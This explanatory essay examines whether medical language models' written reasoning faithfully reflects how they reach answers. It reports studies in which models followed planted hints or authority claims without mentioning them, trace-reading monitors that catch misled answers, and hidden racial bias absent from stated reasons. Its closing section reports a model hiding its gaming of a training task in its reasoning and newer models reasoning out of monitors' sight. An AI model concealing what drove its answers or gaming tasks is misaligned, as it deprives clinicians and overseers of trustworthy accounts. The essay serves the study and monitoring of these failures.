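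A language model writes its output a piece at a time, calculating each piece from all the text before it. Many newer models write a long working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the response that the user sees. The model therefore calculates its response partly from the trace, so the trace can affect the response, whereas a saliency map has no effect on the output it explains. This difference is a good reason to hope that traces are informative, and Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, looked to prompted reasoning as a way to make these models interpretable in medicine. However, the model also works directly from the question, using internal calculations that it never writes down, so the trace may leave out whatever determined the answer.

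### Testing whether the reasons are the real ones

A model's written reasons are faithful if they are the ones that produced its answer. Faithfulness is different from accuracy, since a model can give a true or false account of how it reached a diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

Designers test a model's written reasons by changing something in the question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasons mention what was changed in the question. They can't compare the reasons directly with the model's internal calculations because they can't follow those calculations.

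Suppose a 30-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness, sharp chest pain and a swollen calf after a long flight. A model diagnoses a blood clot in the lung and cites the flight and the calf. The designers then add to the question that a colleague suspects a panic attack, and the model changes its diagnosis to a panic attack, citing her age, her rapid breathing and the sudden onset. Those facts were in the original question, so the colleague's opinion probably changed the answer, but the model's stated reasons don't include it.

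A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so designers should repeat the test. Suppose the model wrongly diagnoses a panic attack in 4 of 100 runs, but in 60 of 100 when the prompt includes a sentence saying that a colleague suspects one. The added sentence accounts for about 56 of those 60 wrong diagnoses. If the model's written reasoning mentions the colleague in only 15 of the 60, it leaves out the sentence's influence in at least about 41 runs (56 − 15).

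Designers can also change a fact about the patient, but the results are harder to interpret. If the woman were pregnant, a clot would be more likely, so a different answer would not be a fault. If she were homeless and the model recommended a psychiatric assessment instead of a scan, a doctor would have to judge whether anything justified the change. The effect of a bare hint is easier to interpret because the hint contains no medical information.

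### Hints that models followed without saying so

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it about half the time, but Claude still followed it more often than ChatGPT did.

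This test was blunt because companies train these models to follow instructions, and a model could reasonably treat a line stating the answer as information from whoever set the exam. That would excuse some of the wrong answers but not the failure to acknowledge the line.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They see this as a sign that many of the stated reasons did not influence the answer. But an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still reach the same answer with one missing.

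Average accuracy across all the questions fell slightly when they deleted the quotations. They also write that deletions more often improved the models' answers than harmed them, but this is misleading because they measured improvement only on the questions that a model had originally got wrong, and harm only on the rest. ChatGPT had originally got eight of the 100 questions wrong.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used hints that more closely resemble mistakes in real medical records, where clinicians may copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note until it looks like confirmed history. They added one sentence in favour of a wrong option to each of 8,627 questions. One version of the sentence gave invented clinical evidence, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. They tested R1-14B, a small model that anyone can download; OSS-120B, a larger one; and GPT-5.4, a commercial model whose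 full trace OpenAI does not release. They examined a subset of 1,153 questions to see whether the models mentioned the hints.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response did not mention the evidence | Response did not mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

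All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the false evidence, but mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 did not mention the assertion in 87% of its responses, and 61% of those responses chose the asserted option. It therefore gave the wrong option without mentioning the assertion in about 53% of its responses (0.87 × 0.61).

A response that doesn't mention the hint means something different when the hint is false evidence. Only 2% of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the false evidence gave the wrong option, so the model had nearly always resisted it. A designer who sees no mention of outside influence can't tell whether the model resisted or followed misleading text in the record unless they know what kind of text it was.

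The hint's effect depended heavily on its apparent source. A bare assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when the assertion seemed to come from an authority, by 53 when it had no stated source, and by only 4 when it seemed to come from the patient. A senior doctor's mistaken note may therefore be more dangerous than a patient's mistaken belief.

### What a reader of the trace can catch

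The traces were much more informative than the responses. For the two models with open traces, the trace mentioned the hint in 81% to 98% of cases. OSS-120B left the assertion out of 93% of its responses but at most 6% of its traces.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then tested whether a reviewer could use this information. The reviewer, another language model called GPT-4.1 mini, read either the trace or the response and scored how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had steered the answer. The researchers did not give it the hint or the correct answer. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of answers to unaltered questions would trigger a false alarm.

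| What the reviewer read | Misled answers caught, general instructions | Misled answers caught, with a description of typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-120B's trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B's trace | 18% | 41% |
| The response only, any model | At most 18% | At most 32% |

This is the best evidence in medicine that written reasoning can help someone catch errors. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the description of typical signs after studying the same answers they used in the test. The reviewer could also compare the reasoning with a clean copy of the case, which made invented evidence easier to spot. A human reviewer might do better or worse.

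False alarms also matter when errors are rare. Suppose that misleading text has corrupted 20 of 1,000 answers. At these rates, the reviewer would catch about 16 of them and raise about 49 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would be genuine. This still helps a designer, who could check about 65 answers instead of all 1,000. Like other explanations, a trace can provide a useful lead even if it is not fully faithful. If it refers to a line in an old note, the designer can delete the line, run the case again and see whether the answer changes.

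Reading a trace is less useful when it doesn't mention the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad studied 40 traces in which R1-14B had followed a hint without mentioning it. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. If the model still tended to choose the wrong option, the written text must have carried the hint's influence. The wrong option typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the hint was false evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

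These results fit the idea that a hint can bias many small steps, each of which looks reasonable to a reader. But the traces came from one small model and were not compared with traces from questions without hints. The late rise after a bare assertion may only mean that models usually settle on an answer near the end.

Many designers of clinical systems can't read the trace. When a hospital or software company builds a product on a leading commercial model, the model's maker usually withholds the full trace, and only the maker can release it. Designers in the earlier cases didn't have this problem because they had built their own models. On the figures above, designers without access to the trace would catch at most 32% of the misled answers, compared with up to 78% for those with it.

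### A bias that the written reasons left out

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a case in which an internal feature revealed more than the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into candidate concepts, on two small language models from Google. They looked for the feature that best distinguished hospital discharge summaries for Black patients from those for White patients, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the top feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

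The researchers then artificially raised this feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and answered whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. When the researchers raised the corresponding feature for White patients, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger.

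The researchers had told the models to state the patient's race first, and after the change the models usually wrote that the patient was Black. But a search of the reasoning for words such as "Black" and "racial" found none. In one example, the model gave the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as the reasons for its "yes". A designer who read only these reasons could not have told that changing the feature had affected the answer.

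The experiment does not prove that race alone changed the answers. Because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, raising it may have suggested violence directly. Hospitals do not alter a model's internal activity, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often race affects ordinary answers. The experiment provides stronger evidence about the written reasons, which omitted a change that the researchers had made themselves.

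Finding the feature helped more with detecting bias than with fixing it. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as estimating risk from clinical notes, switching off the feature did not reliably reduce bias. The standard labels for the features were also unreliable in medicine. One feature was labeled as relating to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in hospital notes it responded to replacement heart valves.

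### Errors found without reading any reasoning

Designers can also ignore the written reasons and test only the answers. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should be able to reject the remaining options, but all six models did worse than on the original questions.

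| Model | Correct on the original questions | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns. Another possibility is that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct in exams, so the models may have learned to avoid it. Human candidates might avoid it too, but the study did not test any. Under either explanation, the original scores overstated how well the models would do when the right answer is not listed, as is normal with a real patient. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length, lost the least accuracy. The analysis dates from March and April 2025, so newer models may lose less.

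The models in this study also wrote out their reasoning step by step, but the researchers needed only the answers to detect the problem. The reasoning might have shown whether a model had failed to reach the diagnosis or had reached it and then avoided the unfamiliar option. A designer would want to know which, because the two failures have different remedies.

Language models are also easier than image models to test for bias between groups of patients. To check an X-ray model on a small group, designers may have to search hospital records for dozens of real patients from that group. With a language model, they can change a few words in a written case and leave everything else the same. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different social details.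 They collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models.

All nine models showed similar patterns. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported these differences.

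*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes similar tests of three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie. A patient's sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected the results more often than education did. The biases varied between models. For instance, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication and recommended transferring uninsured patients more often.

These stress tests support the view that designers can detect serious faults in opaque models from their outputs. The tests have the same limit as a subgroup audit, because Omar and colleagues could find differences only among the 32 versions they had written. Designers could find other details to vary by reading traces. If several traces mentioned that a patient lived far from the hospital, for example, designers could change the distance and see whether the treatment changed. Combining trace reading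 with stress tests is still uncommon, and Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, note a surprising lack of studies on how medical language models reason.

### Will traces stay informative?

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that reasoning traces may become less useful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Among the cases where the model gamed the training task, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

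The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Neither the Google study nor the AISI study is medical. But if a model can answer a medical question without written reasoning, any reasoning it does write may have played no part in the answer.

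OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The best medical results on reasoning traces come from R1-14B and OSS-120B. These models are much less capable than the newest ones, so the results may not apply to the systems that hospitals adopt next.

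Designers who have access to a model's reasoning traces can check whether the traces remain informative by planting the same misleading sentences in a fixed set of cases after every update. If a reviewer reading the traces caught 78 of 100 misled answers from the old version but only 40 of 100 from the new one, the traces would have become less informative, even if the new model's accuracy had improved. The designers would then have to rely more on stress tests of the model's answers.
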